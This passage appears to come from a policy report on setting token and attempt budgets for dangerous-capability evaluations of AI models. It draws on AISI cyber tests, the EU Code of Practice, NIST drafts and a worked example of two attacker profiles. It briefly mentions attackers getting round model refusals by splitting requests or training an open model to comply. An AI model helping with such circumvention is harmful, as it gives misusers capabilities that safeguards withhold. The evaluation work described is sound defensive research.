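| McFadyen and colleagues, five main tests | 10, half with feedback | 5–30 million tokens and 999 submissions | None | None, apart from grading and stopping repetition | Not stated in the main text |
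| Kassianik and colleagues, attack exercises | 3 | $0.80 or $2.10 | None | None | No, and a refusal ended the run |

The reports are much clearer about attempts and budgets than about who or what else took part. AISI's post doesn't say whether Mythos Preview could refuse. The model's 73% success rate on the expert tasks rules out widespread refusal there, but some of the failures could be refusals, in which case an attacker who could get round them would do better than the score suggests. None of the tests is known to have paired the model with a stronger or more willing one, the kind of combination that Jones and colleagues found so effective.

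AISI discloses that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. The three complete attacks in ten attempts are therefore results for an attacker who can set off alerts and start again. AISI says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add defences and real-time responses to future tests.

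Developers' own reports are uneven in a different way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the testing methods of eight developers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in Anthropic's cyber tests and pass@5 results in some of its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 give some results both with and without safeguards, whereas AISI's post does not. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview divides its automated biology tests between two threat models. This makes it easier to see which attacker a result concerns, though evaluators still have to set a budget before they can test a threat model.

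### What the EU Code asks for

The most specific official text on this point is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

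Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The listed methods include training the model further, rewording its instructions, and changing the computing power available during a task or the software and tools around the model. This duty is narrower than matching everything an attacker has, because resources such as a laboratory, a staff of ten or six months of free time are not obviously elicitation capabilities.

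The Code doesn't specify a number of attempts or tokens. It lets each company write its own risk scenarios and requires only that their number and level of detail be appropriate. If a company's scenarios describe only amateurs working alone, the company would have to match only what they can do. Whether the requirement has much effect will therefore depend on how closely the AI Office examines the scenarios.

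Appendix 3.4 is more concrete about what evaluators need:

- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists;
- engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores;
- enough time, for which it considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases.

Evaluators have twenty business days to design the test, run it and analyse the results. That is plenty of time for automated runs but too short for a trial that imitates a team working for months.

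The European Commission's guidance on agents also cites the second paragraph of Appendix 3.2, which requires tests to match the model's expected use, including its tools and supporting software. A company that sells a model as an agent couldn't meet this requirement by testing it only on exam questions.

These requirements apply to the full assessment before a model goes on the market. Between full assessments, companies can run lighter automated tests that don't have to meet them, so the Code allows a test with a small, fixed budget as an early warning.

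Budgets matter more in another part of the Code, which says a company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model counts as similarly safe to an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Suppose both models score 40% with 1 million tokens, but with 50 million the older one scores 45% and the newer one 60%. They look equal only at the smaller budget. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify a budget for the comparison.

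### American and international guidance

In the United States, the guidance is voluntary and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft. Its comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and the entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no final version. NIST released its guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial draft open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

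A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. NIST analyzed results from 22 models with a method that often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do. The results come from three benchmarks that are all sets of questions, so the example doesn't cover long runs in which a model uses tools.

NAAIMES (2026), the international network whose advice on averages and worst-case statistics came up earlier, excludes tests of agents from its guidance, though many of the practices in it also apply to agents. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for those tests. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can follow it and document every run but still get no advice on whether a score of 40% is close to the model's limit.

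### Checking whether the score was still rising

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple check for this, which compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

A doubling is about 30% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, since log10(2) is about 0.301. Dividing the gain from one doubling by 0.301 therefore gives the gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 37% at half the budget and 40% at the full budget, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase.

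This check needs no extra runs. The evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then counts the successes that came within half the budget. If the success rate was still rising as runs reached the full budget, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. In the example, the evaluator should report "at least 40% under these rules".

McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. Small tests can't measure a gain that small. Their 12 FrontierMath problems were run five times each, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. On the 71 capture-the-flag exercises, two late successes in 355 runs are enough to cross the threshold. A slope is therefore much easier to interpret when the evaluator also reports how many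 late successes it depends on.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because runs may have ended early, for example because of a time limit or a rule that stops a model for repeating itself. The level at which the curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't get much further, while the newer version of Mythos Preview had probably levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. AISI had reported in April that the earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, so results can differ even between versions of one model.

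Extending the line is an unreliable way to forecast scores at larger budgets. If the full budget in the example was 10 million tokens, the extended line gives 50% at 100 million and 60% at 1 billion, but it also gives 100% at 10 trillion and more than 100% beyond that. The curve therefore has to bend somewhere, and the slope isn't enough to tell where. The slope is also imprecise. If the true gain from the last doubling could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, the forecast for 1 billion tokens ranges from 47% to 73%.

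The curve can also bend upwards. Suppose a quarter of the tasks need at least 15 million tokens. No run of 10 million can solve them, so the slope contains no information about them, yet the score might jump once the limit reaches 20 million. Forecasts that model the spread of difficulty across tasks are better than a straight line when the extra budget goes on fresh attempts, but they also miss these tasks. The slope supports little more than the claim that a somewhat larger budget would have raised the score.

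### One set of tasks, two attackers

A lower bound is of limited use until somebody decides which budgets matter. For example, an evaluator might set budgets for 20 harmless tasks, each to design a small home robot, such as one that carries laundry. One profile could be a novice with a free weekend, and the other a team of four engineers with funding for three months. The figures in the table are invented, but an evaluator would have to choose a value for every row.

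| | One person, one weekend | Funded team, three months |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 16 hours | 1,920 hours |
| Attempts per design | 5 | 100 |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| Models | One commercial model | Several commercial models and an open one that the team has trained further |
| Checks | A simulator and parts for one robot | A simulator and parts for 20 robots |
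| Token limit for all 20 tasks | 250 million | 100 billion |

Suppose each design has a 5% chance of working, whether the novice or the team asks for it, and the simulator passes every working design and 5% of the faulty ones. The novice generates five designs and builds one of those that pass, which gives a 21% chance of a working robot. The team generates 100 designs and has enough parts to build all of the roughly ten that pass, which gives a chance of over 99%. The score on a one-attempt test would be 5% in both cases.

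Those results depend on the tasks being equally hard, so evaluators can't calculate the answer for the team from a published average. They have to run at least some of the additional attempts.

Automated runs for the team profile are affordable. At the $10 average that AISI and Irregular reported for cyber runs with a 50-million limit, 2,000 runs would cost about $20,000. A trial with 20 novices, each working for one weekend, takes 320 hours and costs $16,000 at the higher of the two hourly rates that Zhang and colleagues paid. A trial with 20 teams costs far more. It takes 38,400 hours, or about $1.9 million at the same hourly rate, and that rate is probably too low for engineers. The team trial also takes three months, by which time the developer may have released another model.

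An evaluator would probably have to test the team profile in parts. Software could make the 100 attempts at each design, and one or two expert teams could then spend a few weeks combining the best results. This method would miss whatever a team learns in its second and third months, and the evaluator would need to disclose that in the report.

For harmful tasks, the profiles also determine which version of the model to test. The person with a weekend would mostly face the finished model and its refusals. The team has time to split requests or train an open model to comply, so a helpful-only version is a better guide to what the team could achieve.

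A funded team can do everything a novice can, but McFadyen and colleagues give a reason to test both: results at small budgets show how accessible a capability is. Two models could have the same score at 50 million tokens even if one helps only a few funded teams and the other helps anybody with a free weekend. The second model gives many more people the means to cause harm.

### The case for fixed budgets

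AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. There are good reasons to fix a budget, even though this argument, taken literally, counts against any fixed budget.

A fixed budget lets evaluators compare models over time. AISI's results on its easier capture-the-flag tasks go back to models from November 2022, all tested with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The change from ten runs to five makes the newer averages less precise but doesn't bias them. If AISI had raised the limit with each new model, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues, who criticise small budgets more than most, also recommend matched budgets for tracking trends, as long as the comparison covers a wide range of budgets.

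Cost is a strong reason to limit attempts and token budgets on the longest tasks, but a weaker one on a typical cyber task at $10 a run. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. On MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. At the rate for AISI's cyber runs, a run of that size would cost at least $200, and five runs at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $71,000 for one model. A larger budget may also fail to improve results. Seah and colleagues doubled the limit for a model that kept running out of tokens and saw almost no change.

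A fixed budget keeps evaluators from making claims about attackers with unlimited means. No test can refute the claim that someone with enough money and patience would eventually succeed, because a longer test might always have gone differently. Such an attacker might also succeed without the model, in which case their success would not be evidence of uplift. With a stated budget, evaluators can make a claim that evidence could contradict, such as that a model completes fewer than 5% of a set of tasks with $100 of computing and ten attempts.

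Wei and colleagues gave their attacker a fixed computing budget to match policy discussions of risk and liability, in which a developer's responsibility may depend on which modifications it could have foreseen. They also ruled out outside help, partly because such help would obscure how much of the risk came from the tested model. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered modified models up to a set amount of additional training, but the governor vetoed it.

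These arguments support having a limit, but not keeping a small one. They also don't settle whether to fix the number of tokens or the amount of money. A fixed number of tokens is best for comparing models. But tokens tend to get cheaper, so an evaluator who wants to know what a person with $10 can do would have to raise the token limit as prices fall. If the price halved every year, the $10 that buys 50 million tokens today would buy 200 million in two years.

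Evaluators can use a small budget for most runs and a large one for a few. On The Last Ones, for example, AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when additional tokens stop helping a model complete new tasks. Such a budget would differ between models and probably rise over time, so evaluators would have to rerun older models at the new limit to keep the comparison fair. They can't do this once a developer withdraws a model, which is a good reason to run a few large-budget tests while it is still available.
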